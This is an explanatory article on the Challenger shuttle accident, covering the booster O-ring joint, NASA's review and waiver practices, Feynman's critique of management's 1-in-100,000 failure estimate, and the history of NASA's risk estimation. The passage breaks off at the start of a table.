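# Organizational pressure and failure estimates in the Challenger shuttle program

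## The shuttle, its booster seals and the two estimates

The space shuttle was a partly reusable American spacecraft that carried crews and cargo into orbit from 1981 to 2011. On 28 January 1986, on the program's twenty-fifth flight, the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died. Before the accident, managers at NASA, the American space agency, put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. Engineers who worked on the hardware put it near 1 in 100, about a thousand times higher. Much of the argument over why the estimates differed concerns a rubber seal in the booster rockets.

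### The vehicle

At launch the shuttle had three main elements. The orbiter, roughly as large as a mid-size airliner, held the crew, the cargo and three main engines. Those engines drew liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen from the External Tank, a 154-foot aluminum cylinder that also served as the structural backbone of the stack. A Solid Rocket Booster stood on each side of the tank. The boosters supplied about 80 percent of the thrust at lift-off, burned for roughly two minutes and then fell away, so that NASA could recover and reuse them.

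NASA chose this arrangement in 1972, largely because solid boosters were expected to be cheaper to develop than liquid-fueled ones, although no American astronauts had ridden on them before. A crew had no survivable way to abort a flight while the boosters were firing, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report to the President* (1986). President Reagan had appointed the commission, led by former secretary of state William Rogers, to investigate the accident.

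### How the field joint worked

Morton Thiokol made the booster motors in Utah. Each motor was about 116 feet long, too long to travel by rail in one piece. Thiokol therefore joined steel sections, each about 12 feet across, into four segments, filled these with propellant and shipped them to the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Workers there stacked the segments, making three connections per booster and six for the whole shuttle. NASA called these connections, made at the launch site, field joints.

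At a field joint, the bottom rim of the upper segment ended in a tongue called the tang. The tang slid down into the clevis, a U-shaped groove on the top rim of the segment below, and 177 steel pins locked the two together. Metal against metal could not hold back high-pressure gas, so two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran all the way around the booster and pressed against the tang. Hot gas leaking outward would meet the primary O-ring first, with the secondary O-ring behind it as a backup. Heat-resistant putty filled the space between the segments on the propellant side to keep the gas off the rubber.

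The seal relied on pressure from the motor. At ignition the gas was supposed to push the putty outward, compressing the air in front of the primary O-ring. The air would then drive the ring into the gap between tang and clevis and hold it there. Engineers call this pressure actuation, and it had to happen quickly. The Rogers Commission found that the pressure should ideally reach the ring within the first 100 to 200 milliseconds, because the gap was widening. It widened fastest at 200 to 300 milliseconds and was fully open at about 600.

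Thiokol's engineers expected pressure inside the motor to bend the tang and the inner leg of the clevis toward each other, squeezing the O-rings tighter. In 1977 they filled a motor case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor and found that the two parts bent away from each other instead. Arnold Thompson, Thiokol's supervisor of structures, later told the Rogers Commission that he thought the opening at the primary O-ring had reached 52 thousandths of an inch. This effect is called joint rotation. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in NASA's history of its Marshall Space Flight Center, attributes it to the difference in stiffness between the joint and the walls on either side. Under pressure, the thinner walls bulge outward more than the thick joint does, which levers the tang and clevis apart.

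Joint rotation made both O-rings less able to seal. The primary O-ring had to follow a surface that was moving away from it, and cold rubber springs back slowly. In the Commission's tests, a compressed ring at 75 °F recovered its shape five times as readily as one at 30 °F. The secondary O-ring had no gas pressure behind it as long as the primary held, so it could lose contact with the metal. If the primary failed late in the ignition sequence, the secondary might no longer be in position to seal.

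Engineers disagreed from the start about how much this mattered. Thiokol's engineers pointed out that the 1977 test had put the same rings through 20 pressure cycles, and that the rings leaked only in the last. Leon Ray and John Miller, engineers at Marshall, which supervised the contract, wanted a redesign. In a January 1979 memo they called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable". Marshall's managers sided with Thiokol, mainly because full-scale test motors kept firing without a leak.

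Hot gas reached the O-rings in flight, which neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected, and the engineers who inspected recovered boosters recorded two kinds of damage. Erosion occurs when hot gas burns away some of the rubber. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, it burned 0.053 inch into a primary ring 0.280 inch thick, nearly a fifth of the way through. Blow-by is leakage of hot gas past a ring. On a flight in October 1985, gas got past the primary ring in two field joints of the left booster without eroding either ring. Erosion and blow-by could also occur together. The nozzle joint had its own O-rings, which were damaged more often than those in the field joints, so a count of "O-ring problems" depends a good deal on whether it includes the nozzle.

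### The accident

Challenger lifted off at 11:38 a.m. in air at 36 °F (2 °C), 15 °F colder than at any earlier launch, although Thiokol engineers had argued against the launch in a telephone conference the evening before. Within seven tenths of a second, a camera caught a puff of gray smoke near the lowest field joint of the right booster, and eight darker puffs had followed by 2.5 seconds. The leak then disappeared from view, perhaps because combustion debris had temporarily plugged it. At about 59 seconds, a flame broke out at the same joint. It grew into a steady plume that struck the External Tank and the strut holding the booster to it. Hydrogen was escaping from the tank by 65 seconds. At 72 seconds the strut broke or tore loose, the booster swung into the tank, and the propellants burned almost explosively while aerodynamic forces pulled the orbiter apart. The Rogers Commission concluded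 that the joint's pressure seal had failed because of "a faulty design unacceptably sensitive to a number of factors", including temperature.

### Who certified a flight

NASA divided responsibility for the shuttle among its field centers. Marshall, in Huntsville, Alabama, managed the boosters, the External Tank and the main engines. The Johnson Space Center in Houston managed the orbiter and housed the manager of the whole program. Kennedy assembled and launched the vehicle. Before every flight, these centers and their contractors went through the Flight Readiness Review, a series of meetings that began at Level IV, with the companies that built the parts, and ended at Level I, at NASA headquarters in Washington.

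| Level | Who, at the time of Challenger's last flight | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| IV | Contractors, including Morton Thiokol | Certified in writing that their own hardware was ready |
| III | Project managers at Marshall and Johnson; for the boosters, Lawrence Mulloy of Marshall | Received the contractors' certificates and reviewed each element |
| II | The program manager at Johnson, Arnold Aldrich | Collected an endorsement for every element of the shuttle |
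| I | The Associate Administrator for Space Flight at headquarters, Jesse Moore | Chaired the final review, about two weeks before launch |

Forty-eight hours before launch, a smaller Mission Management Team took over, and it met again on the last day to deal with open questions and the weather. In such a system, the people at the top depend on what each level below them chooses to pass on. The Rogers Commission found no mention of the O-ring problems in the chain of readiness reviews for 51-L, Challenger's last flight.

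### Criticality and waivers

NASA also ranked parts by the consequences of their failure. A Criticality 1 part had no backup, and its failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew. A Criticality 1R part had equally bad failure consequences but did have a backup. The R stood for redundancy.

In November 1980 NASA listed the field joint as Criticality 1R, on the understanding that the secondary O-ring would seal if the primary did not. NASA conceded in the same entry that nobody could verify this once the motor had passed about 40 percent of its maximum expected pressure, because joint rotation might by then have loosened the secondary ring. After further tests, Marshall's management accepted this and changed the rating to Criticality 1 on 17 December 1982.

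Because of the change, the joint no longer met the program's own rules, which required nearly every subsystem to be "fail-safe", or able to suffer one failure and still let the mission end safely. NASA could have grounded the shuttle or redesigned the joint. Instead, it issued a waiver, a signed decision to fly even though a safety requirement is not met. L. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed it on 28 March 1983, days before the shuttle's sixth flight.

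In the waiver, NASA formally accepted a joint with a single dependable seal, but it is less clear what the signatories believed. Glynn Lunney, then the program manager at Johnson, took part in approving the waiver. He told the Rogers Commission that he had expected two working seals in most cases, and only one when the dimensions of the parts happened to combine badly.

A waiver could also lift a restriction on a particular flight. In July 1985, after a primary O-ring in a nozzle joint failed to seal, Marshall placed a launch constraint on later flights, which meant the problem had to be resolved before the shuttle could fly. Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the constraint when they reviewed 51-L.

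### What 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 mean

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Commission, and his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, gives the two figures as the ends of a range. The higher estimate of risk, roughly 1 in 100, came from the working engineers, and the lower one came from management. Each figure therefore represents the general view of a group.

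Both estimates are meant to give the probability that a single flight ends in the loss of the vehicle and its crew. If that probability is p and stays the same from flight to flight, the probability of at least one loss in n flights is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Over a program of 100 flights, the two estimates give very different results.

| Loss probability per flight | Expected losses in 100 flights | Chance of at least one loss in 100 flights |
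|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 | about 63 percent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | about 0.1 percent |

NASA should have expected to lose a shuttle and its crew within about the first hundred flights if the engineers' estimate was right, whereas the managers' estimate implied that it could launch a shuttle every day for almost three centuries before expecting a loss. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before January 1986, but that record could not settle which estimate was right, because a shuttle with a 1 in 100 chance of loss per flight would still complete 24 safe flights about 79% of the time. Anyone trying to tell the two estimates apart needed other evidence, such as damaged parts.

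The formula rests on the unstated assumption that every flight was equally dangerous, which was not true. A per-flight figure is an average, and a launch in unusual cold can be much more dangerous than average.

Discussions of the shuttle often confuse the chance of losing the vehicle with the chance that one of its components fails. The shuttle needed both of its boosters, so if each had a 1 in 100 chance of failing catastrophically, booster failures alone would destroy the shuttle on about 1 flight in 50. Similarly, the boosters had six field joints between them, and a 1 in 600 chance of burn-through at each joint would produce about a 1 in 100 chance of losing the vehicle, not counting risks from the engines, the tank or the landing.

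A main engine failure did not necessarily mean the loss of the shuttle, because the orbiter had three engines and could abort a flight on two. Feynman reported separate estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a mission failure. An independent consultant put it at 1 or 2 in 100, Marshall's engineers at 1 in 300, and NASA management at 1 in 100,000. Management gave the same figure for the entire vehicle. Both of its figures can be right only if almost every engine failure left the crew alive or if the boosters, the tank and the orbiter added practically no risk of their own.

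Four explanations of the gap between managers' and engineers' estimates have shaped the debate. Feynman held that NASA's management exaggerated the shuttle's reliability, either to persuade outsiders or to reassure itself. NASA officials argued that failure rates from uncrewed rockets do not apply to a vehicle built for people, so engineering judgment, an expert's assessment made without a formal calculation, is the better guide. A third explanation is production pressure, in which the schedule and budget pushed the program to keep launching and made unwelcome warnings less likely to reach the people who could stop a flight. The sociologist Diane Vaughan proposed normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to accept departures from its own standard in small steps, without anyone deciding to take a reckless risk.

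## Feynman's account: managers overstated reliability

In Appendix F, Feynman tried to find out why management had so much faith in the shuttle. He compared management's estimate of the chance of failure with the flight history of other rockets, the running record of the main engines, the paperwork NASA used to certify parts, and the opinions of engineers he met. He concluded that the shuttle flew with a chance of failure "of the order of a percent", and that NASA's management exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy".

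### Counting rocket failures

In a lecture, Feynman (1987) retold a story he heard from Louis Ullian, the range safety officer. Ullian had to decide whether the shuttle should carry explosive charges so that controllers on the ground could destroy it if it was falling toward a city. Senior NASA managers told him to leave the charges off because, they said, the chance of failure was only 1 in 100,000. Ullian estimated that it was about 1 in 100.

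Ullian had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of earlier solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought this rate was too high for the shuttle because it included the first few flights of new designs, when engineers are still finding their mistakes. For mature rockets he suggested 1 in 50. He thought NASA might get below 1 in 100 with special care in choosing and inspecting parts, but he doubted that 1 in 1,000 was possible with the technology of the time. The 1 in 25 rate comes from counted failures, but the lower rates are Feynman's judgment, and he gives no separate tally for mature rockets.

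All of these figures are for a single rocket. The shuttle had two boosters, so even a failure rate of 1 in 100 per rocket means about 1 in 50 per flight, which is worse than the engineers' estimate for the whole vehicle. The shuttle's record did not contradict the pessimistic figures. Its boosters had fired 48 times without a catastrophe before Challenger's last flight, and boosters that fail 1 time in 50 would get through 48 firings without a failure about 38 percent of the time.

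NASA objected that uncrewed rockets were a poor guide to the risk of a crewed vehicle. Feynman replied that if the true risk were 1 in 100,000, every flight would be perfect and nobody could work out a precise figure from the flight record. But NASA had seen many problems with the hardware, as would be expected if the risk were much higher. Such problems, including near misses and perhaps an accident, could be used to estimate the risk with ordinary statistics.

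### What the engine staff wrote down

Feynman wanted to know whether the boosters were a special case, so he asked Marshall to let him talk to a couple of main-engine engineers with no managers present. Managers came anyway, including Judson Lovingood, deputy manager of the shuttle projects office, who assured him that engineers and management did not disagree about the engines as they had about the boosters. In the lecture, Feynman said he asked Lovingood and three engineers to each write down the probability that the engines would cause a flight to fail. The engineers all wrote about 1 in 200. Lovingood wrote that he could not quantify it. When Feynman pressed him, he said the reliability was 100 percent, then added "minus epsilon", a mathematician's term for a very small amount. Feynman asked how small, and Lovingood said 1 in 100,000.

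This story is unusually well confirmed because Lovingood later sued a broadcaster over a television film that dramatized it. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against him in *Lovingood v. Discovery Communications, Inc* (2020), and its opinion summarizes the version in Feynman's memoir. In that version, one engineer wrote "99-44/100% pure", an old slogan for Ivory soap, or a failure chance of about 1 in 180. Another wrote something equivalent to 1 in 200, and the third wrote 1 in 300. Lovingood denied under oath ever saying "100 percent", but he agreed that he had given the 1 in 100,000 figure. He also said that Feynman remembered the meeting so well that he must have had a tape recorder.

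Appendix F includes a wider set of estimates because Feynman also spoke informally to engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, and to an independent engineer who had consulted for NASA.

| Who gave the estimate | Chance that the main engines cause a mission failure |
|---|---|
| Independent consultant | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Marshall engineers | 1 in 300 |
| Feynman | No lower than 1 in 500 |
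| Rocketdyne engineers | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Feynman based his own estimate on the engines' running record. They had run for about 250,000 seconds in total, in flight and on test stands, and had failed seriously perhaps 16 times. Thirteen of those failures came in the first half of the running time and only three in the second, evidently because the engineers were fixing problems. Feynman allowed for this by guessing that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one new surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so 250,000 seconds is equivalent to 500 missions for one engine, and one surprise in that time is a rate of 1 in 500 per engine per mission.

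With three engines, the chance of a surprise on each flight is about 1 in 167. Some surprises would affect only one engine, and the shuttle could abort on the other two. Feynman therefore thought he could not justify an estimate below 1 in 500 for the risk of mission failure from unknown faults. Known but unsolved faults would add to that risk.

Feynman's estimate was generous, since the three failures in the second half of the record, taken at face value, come to about 1 in 83 per engine per mission. Even with his lower figure, management's 1 in 100,000 could be right only if about one surprise in 600 caused a mission failure and the known faults added almost nothing to the risk.

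### The "safety factor of three"

Much of Appendix F is about the arguments that NASA officials used to accept damaged hardware. The best known involves the O-rings. On flight 51-C, in January 1985, hot gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one third of its radius. Engineers had found in an experiment that a ring failed only when it was cut to a depth of one full radius. Officials reviewing the risk before Challenger's last flight concluded that there was "a safety factor of three".

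Feynman thought this was a strange use of the term "safety factor" and used a bridge to explain why. Engineers might design a bridge to carry a certain load without any beam cracking, then make it strong enough for three times that load to allow for heavier traffic or flawed steel. If the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the design has failed and the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. Likewise, the O-rings were not supposed to erode at all.

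The comparison measured the gap between the damage seen so far and the damage that would break the seal. That gap was reassuring only if someone knew how deep the next erosion could go, and nobody did. Erosion appeared on some flights and joints but not others, for reasons NASA did not understand. It had already gone deeper once, on the shuttle's second flight, to about 38 percent of the radius. Blow-by also showed that a ring could leak with little or no erosion.

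NASA had a mathematical model of erosion, which seemed to supply the missing understanding. The modelers treated the hot gas as a jet striking the rubber and calculated the heat at the point where the jet stopped. This part was reasonable physics. To estimate how much rubber the heat would erode, they plotted data on a similar material on logarithmic scales and drew a straight line through it, which implied that erosion grew as the heat raised to the power 0.58. They then adjusted other numbers until the model matched the erosion they had seen.

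Feynman objected less to fitting a curve than to "believing the answer". Some data points were at twice the curve's value and others at half, so he considered erosion twice as deep as predicted unsurprising. That scatter alone would cut the supposed safety factor of three to one and a half. The strength of the gas jet added more uncertainty because it depended on holes in the putty that nobody could predict.

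Feynman had met this kind of reasoning early in the investigation, at a briefing at NASA headquarters. One page of recommendations began with a warning that the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint was "most critical". Further down was the advice that, according to analysis of existing data, it was safe to continue flying. When Feynman asked about the analysis, he learned that it was a computer model of how the rubber would burn.

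### The turbine-blade rule

Engine makers usually test materials first, then individual parts, then the complete engine. The shuttle main engine's designers instead put the whole engine together first, with relatively little study of the parts, so faults turned up in finished engines, where they were expensive to trace. The engine was meant to last for 55 missions, but mechanics had to replace its high-pressure fuel turbopump after every three or four missions' worth of use.

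NASA initially based its engine certification on a Federal Aviation Administration rule. Before an engine can be certified for a given running time, its maker must run two samples for twice that time without a failure, and a cracked turbine blade counts as a failure. NASA at first planned to certify engines for ten missions, so each sample had to run for the equivalent of twenty. But its mechanics replaced major parts so often that no engine stayed the same for long, so NASA applied the rule to components instead and dropped the ten-mission requirement.

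Then inspectors found cracks in the second-stage blades of the fuel turbopump. NASA measured blade life in seconds at full power, counting each second at the shuttle's usual, slightly lower setting as half a second. By this measure, the earliest cracks had appeared at 1,375 seconds, and NASA made that the limit for all such blades.

People who defended the limit said that it was actually conservative. One turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack, and half of that is 1,900. Feynman found three faults in the argument:

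- It relied on a single favorable sample. Two other turbines had run for at least 3,800 seconds, and they had 17 cracked blades between them.
- The twofold margin had gone. NASA was allowing blades to run for as long as the ones that had cracked, where the original rule would have allowed half as long.
- The cracks could have formed up to 275 seconds earlier than the limit implied. Inspectors *found* them at 1,375 seconds, but the last clean inspection had been at 1,100, and some later experiments produced cracks at 1,150.

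A true twofold margin would have set the limit at 550 seconds, half the time at the last clean inspection. Each flight used up roughly 250 seconds of blade life, so the blades would have been replaced about every two flights, but NASA's limit permitted five. Challenger was due to end its last flight with one engine very close to the limit.

Some at NASA also argued that only a broken blade, not a cracked one, should count as a failure. By that definition no engine had ever failed. On this view, cracking was a maintenance problem rather than a safety problem, because inspectors could look for cracks between flights and replace any bad blades. Feynman admitted that this might be true. Three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with a few cracked blades without any blade breaking off, and a redesigned blade had so far not cracked at all. The engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight.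 The blades are therefore poor evidence that an engine was about to destroy a shuttle, but they are good evidence that each time the hardware fell short, NASA reinterpreted the rule in a way the hardware could meet.

Feynman argued that engineering could not keep up with the launch schedule under the original, conservative rules. He said people therefore altered the rules subtly, often with arguments that sounded logical, so that they could still certify flights in time.

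### The software group

The shuttle's flight software, more than 250,000 lines of code that controlled the entire ascent to orbit, was held to a stricter standard. Programmers checked each new line, then each module, then progressively larger combinations up to the complete system. A separate group then tried to find fault with the result, as if it were a customer testing a delivered product. Any error this group found was treated as very serious and traced to its origin, even though it had done no harm. The group had found only about six such errors in the history of the program. By the same standard, the first eroded O-ring in the boosters would have counted as a failure, however well the flight had gone.

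Feynman saw no sign here of people gradually fooling themselves while their standards slipped. In the lecture he added that the software engineers and their managers communicated well. But managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests, which they considered unnecessary so late in the program. Standards were lower for the sensors that supplied data to the computers. Certain temperature sensors sometimes failed, and NASA was still using them 18 months later, when two failed at once and it had to call off a launch. It used the same kind again on a later flight.

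All these groups worked for the same agency under the same top management, so senior managers' attitude cannot be the whole explanation. Feynman did not work out what protected the software. It may have been the independent testers, or the fact that program errors are easy to reproduce and hard to explain away.

### Why management gave the figure

Appendix F gives two possible reasons for management's estimate of a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure. Managers may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's "perfection and success" to secure funding. Or they may have sincerely believed the number, which would mean that they and their engineers were hardly communicating. Feynman did not choose between these explanations. He was more certain about the harm: ordinary citizens, such as Christa McAuliffe, the schoolteacher who died on Challenger, had been encouraged to fly as if the shuttle were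 as safe as an airliner.

In the lecture, Feynman combined the two reasons into one story. After the Moon landings, NASA had a large staff and needed a project to keep it employed. To win over Congress, it exaggerated how cheap the shuttle would be and how often it could fly. The people at the top then preferred not to hear from engineers that the shuttle could not fly so often, or might not work, because not knowing let them be more "honest" when they asked for money. Feynman called this only a theory and admitted that many people had explained to him why it was wrong.

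Feynman had better evidence for the poor communication than for the motive. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory briefed him before the Commission first met, and the second line of his notes mentions scorched O-rings. Senior NASA managers said they had known nothing about the seal problem. At Kennedy, the head of booster assembly told Feynman he had reprimanded workers for using too much pressure to squeeze booster segments back into a round shape. The foreman had never heard of any reprimand, and the workers had followed the manual. But Feynman did not identify any manager who reported a lower risk than they privately believed.

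Lovingood's testimony suggests another possibility, that a manager may repeat a figure because his organization has adopted it, without having calculated it and perhaps without having thought much about whether he believes it. He described the 1 in 100,000 as "the official NASA number", according to the trial court's opinion in his lawsuit, *Lovingood v. Discovery Commc'ns, Inc* (Haikala, 2017). After the meeting he sent Feynman the document it came from, a NASA safety study for flights carrying plutonium.

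### How well the account holds up

The famous exchange at Marshall involved three engineers and one manager discussing one component in the same room, shortly after the Challenger accident. They might have given lower failure estimates a year earlier. Feynman heard that the engine staff had kept their fingers crossed on every flight, and that when they saw the explosion they were sure the engines had caused it. This suggests they were worried before the accident, but Feynman heard it only afterwards.

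According to the memoir, Feynman asked for the chance that an engine failure would leave a flight uncompleted. Lovingood insisted that this was very different from the chance of losing the vehicle and crew, since the shuttle had safeguards against engine failure and could abort. Haikala agreed that the distinction was significant, so the engineers' 1 in 200 is not an estimate of the chance of losing the shuttle. The distinction does not justify management's 1 in 100,000, though, because all four men answered the same question and their answers still differed by a factor of about 500. Management's figure is even harder to defend as an answer to the question Lovingood says he heard, since an uncompleted flight is more likely than a lost one.

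The 1 in 100 failure estimate for the whole shuttle has weaker support than its fame suggests. Feynman attributed it to "the working engineers", but the only person he named as giving it for the whole vehicle was Ullian, a safety officer who based it on other rockets. Lovingood testified that neither NASA nor its engineers had ever addressed the probability of total loss. His testimony is hard to reconcile with Ullian's argument over the explosive charges, which was about this kind of failure.

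Opinion also did not divide neatly between engineers and managers. Rocketdyne's engineers, who knew the engine best, estimated the risk to be about 33 times lower than Marshall's engineers did and only ten times higher than management did. The independent consultant gave the highest estimate, so a person's stake in the product may have mattered more than their job title. But these estimates came from informal conversations, and Rocketdyne's engineers may have had more faith in their repairs or defined failure more narrowly. *The Challenger Accident*, which draws on documents from before the accident and later testimony, similarly reports that Marshall's engineers and managers both concluded that the booster joints were not hazardous. Some engineers disagreed, including Ray and Miller in 1979 and the Thiokol engineers who opposed the launch. Still, if many engineers shared their managers'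 confidence, exaggeration by managers cannot fully explain why the shuttle kept flying.

Feynman's case against the 1 in 100,000 estimate does not depend on these conversations. No record of flights or engine tests could have established so low a figure, and existing records pointed to a risk at least a couple of hundred times higher. His criticisms of the safety factor and the blade limit don't depend on the poll either, because they concern arguments NASA used to certify hardware. Fitting erosion curves and setting blade limits is engineers' work, however, so in this part of Appendix F Feynman is describing self-deception by engineers as much as deception by managers.

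## The defence of engineering judgment over calculated odds

A Johnson Space Center safety study dated 15 February 1985, which Lovingood sent to Feynman, sets out NASA's objection to using failure rates from uncrewed rockets. It argues that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0", and links this to a difference in philosophy between crewed and uncrewed programs, "numerical probability usage versus engineering judgment". Feynman quoted both passages in Appendix F but could not tell whether the first meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

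Many people at NASA sincerely trusted engineering judgment over calculated odds. In their view, the failure estimate of 1 in 100,000 was never calculated, so it made little sense to criticize it as bad arithmetic. NASA made spacecraft safe by looking for weak points and changing the design to remove them. It had tried calculating the odds once, for the Apollo Moon program, and the answer had been badly wrong.

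### The Apollo calculation

A probabilistic risk assessment calculates the chance of an accident from the chances of the events that could lead to it. One of its basic rules is that if a system needs every part to work, its reliability is the product of its parts' reliabilities. The rule is usually credited to Robert Lusser, a German engineer who worked on the V-1 flying bomb and later joined Wernher von Braun's rocket team in Huntsville. Lusser applied it to von Braun's plans for reaching the Moon, announced that they would fail, and returned to Germany. The story comes from *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions* (Jones, 2015), one of several papers on NASA's attitude to risk by Jones, an engineer at the agency's Ames Research Center.

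Multiplying the reliabilities of many parts makes the result very sensitive to small amounts of pessimism about each one. If a hypothetical spacecraft has 1,000 parts that must all work, and each is 99.9 percent reliable, the spacecraft succeeds about 37 percent of the time. If a cautious analyst enters 99.7 percent instead, the calculated success rate drops to just under 5 percent.

Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, reports that NASA's analysis of Apollo put the chance of success at "less than 5 percent". The agency's administrator feared that "the numbers could do irreparable harm" if the public saw them, and stopped the work. A design team under the Apollo manager Joseph Shea made another early forecast, which Jones (2019) quotes in *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering*. The team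 predicted that 30 astronauts would die before three came back safely, even if every element worked at least as well as anything built before.

Apollo went on to land on the Moon in six of seven attempts. A launch pad fire killed three astronauts during a ground test in 1967, and an exploding oxygen tank nearly killed the crew of Apollo 13, but nobody died in space. If each attempt had had a 5 percent chance of success, the probability of six or more successes in seven would have been about 1 in 10 million. NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, was still citing this experience in March 1986. He told a House hearing that the results had been "so pessimistic that we threw away the study", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed*.

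Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, attribute the analysis's wrong result to its inputs. The analysts did not know how often many subsystems would fail, so they deliberately entered high rates to be safe. A fuller analysis would have used average rates and carried the uncertainty through to the result, but the methods were still at an early stage and the software did not exist. NASA then blamed the whole method for the wrong result.

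Jones instead thinks that the forecasts frightened people into being careful. After the fire, anyone on Apollo could challenge a design at any time, and Jones credits this intense effort with making the program more successful than forecast. The effort surely helped, but it is hard to believe that it turned a 5 percent chance into six successes out of seven, especially as Shea's team had already assumed work at least as good as any done before. Pessimistic inputs probably account for most of the forecasting error.

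After Apollo, some at NASA rejected calculated odds altogether. The program's head of reliability and safety decided that "Statistics don't count for anything" and that careful design was what reduced risk. Seven lunar landing flights were too few to support that conclusion. They discredited a forecast of near-certain failure, but they could not show whether the true risk was 1 in 10 or 1 in 100,000. If each flight had carried a 1 in 10 chance of killing its crew, there would still have been a 48 percent chance that all seven crews came home.

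### Failure modes and critical items

NASA's alternative to calculated odds was a serious engineering method, and its staff were defending it well before Challenger. Williams (1981), in *Lessons from NASA*, explained that some usual reliability engineering tools, such as running parts until they wear out, were impractical for spacecraft. NASA instead relied on sound design principles, screened every part, and tested the complete spacecraft or a prototype. After the Apollo fire, it also put safety activities under a single office and introduced formal, documented hazard analysis (Rice, *Apollo Experience Report*).

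The shuttle program relied mainly on failure modes and effects analysis. Engineers examined how each piece of hardware could fail and what would then happen to the vehicle. For example, if an O-ring in a field joint failed to seal, hot gas would escape and NASA might lose the shuttle and crew. Engineers tried to design out any single failure that could cause a catastrophe. Whatever they could not remove went on the Critical Items List, with a criticality rating and a "retention rationale", a written case for keeping the part as it was.

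This was a good way for engineers to find weak points where a design change or a backup would help, and it gave managers a list of parts that deserved special attention. But the analyses could be incomplete. When NASA and its contractors reviewed them after Challenger, the number of critical items rose from 2,369 to 4,686.

Neither the analysis nor the list showed how likely a failure was. On the Rogers Commission's recommendation, the National Research Council audited NASA's review. *Risk Assessment and Risk Management*, a chapter of the resulting report, reports that NASA defined risk as "the chance (qualitative)" of a loss but acknowledged that nobody formally estimated or recorded those chances. Boards and senior managers made subjective judgments and approved written rationales. The retention rationales often contained evidence that could have been used to estimate risk, but the auditors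 found that NASA used them only to argue for waivers.

Without probabilities, the criticality ratings can put dangers in the wrong order. The National Research Council's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* demonstrates this with made-up numbers. A Criticality 1 part, with no backup, fails on 1 flight in 1,000, and 1 in 100 of those failures destroys the shuttle. The chance of losing the shuttle this way is 1 in 100,000. A Criticality 1R part does have a backup, but the part fails on 1 flight in 100, and technicians check the backup only every third flight. There is a 1 percent chance that the backup is already dead when the crew needs it, and otherwise a 5 percent chance that it fails in use:

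0.01 + (0.99 × 0.05) = 0.0595

If both fail, the shuttle is almost certainly lost. The chance of both failing is about 0.01 × 0.0595, or 1 in 1,700, so the part with a backup is about 60 times more dangerous than the part without one.

After the accident, NASA proposed to rank critical items with labels such as "likely" and "unlikely". The Council pointed out that engineers could not use these labels to decide whether to first fix a fault that is likely to occur but unlikely to destroy the vehicle, or one that is unlikely to occur but likely to destroy it. With the Council's sample values, the first fault destroys the vehicle on 1 flight in 10,000 and the second on 1 flight in 200,000, but two engineers who use the words differently could easily reach the opposite ranking.

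The Critical Items List also dealt with failures one at a time. Paté-Cornell and Dillon note that redundant parts can be a greater threat than a single part with no backup if each fails often and they tend to fail together. The two O-rings in the field joint were such parts, since joint rotation and cold weakened both at once. Safety factors were limited too, because the same factor adds more safety in one system than in another and so can't be converted into a probability.

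### Where 1 in 100,000 came from

NASA might have avoided estimating the shuttle's chance of failure if it had not planned to launch plutonium. Galileo, a Jupiter probe that NASA intended to launch on a shuttle in 1986, was to get its electricity from the heat of decaying plutonium. A year after Challenger, the Los Angeles Times' *Launch of Deep-Space Payloads in Limbo* reported that an accident on the launch pad could have released cancer-causing radiation over central Florida. Every nuclear-powered mission needed a safety analysis report, and these reports relied on probabilistic methods, according to Bennett's *Overview of the U. S. Flight Safety Process for Space Nuclear Power* (1981). Launching Galileo therefore required an estimate of how likely a shuttle was to fail.

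Jones describes three attempts to estimate the risk of failure. In the first, a NASA contractor identified the solid boosters as the greatest risk and found that such rockets had failed on about 1 launch in 40. NASA, as the sponsor, set this record aside and used "engineering judgment" to substitute much lower figures, 1 in 1,000 in one version and 1 in 10,000 at the lowest.

The Air Force then reviewed the contractor's work and objected that the contractor had gathered failure data and then disregarded it in favor of an "arbitrary assignment of risk levels apparently per sponsor direction". The reviewers found "no quantitative justification at all" for the lower figures, and thought the track record suggested a failure rate of around 1 in 100. The third attempt, Johnson's own internal analysis, put the probability of booster failure at 1 in 100,000.

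Paté-Cornell and Dillon explain how such a low figure could enter a risk study. The studies before the Challenger accident had small budgets and tight limits on the data they could use. NASA required the analysts to treat its experts' opinions as data, alongside the limited record of past performance. The experts put booster failure at 1 in 100,000 per flight, and nobody had to support this with a formal analysis of how the booster's parts might fail together. Even if an analyst did every later step correctly, the result would still depend on an unsupported opinion.

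Outside experts disputed NASA's figure of 1 in 100,000 for booster failure before the accident. The Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Panel, which assessed nuclear launches for the White House, had members from NASA, the Energy Department and the Pentagon. It put the risk at 1 in 1,000, based on work by three professional risk analysts who had used the record of 1,903 solid-rocket launches. Colonel John Joyce, the Pentagon's member, testified in March 1986 that the panel had raised the matter with NASA several times, but "couldn't stretch the historical data" as far as NASA's figure. The dispute was still unsettled when Challenger flew.

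| Source of the booster estimate | Basis | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's count | Past launches | About 1 in 40 |
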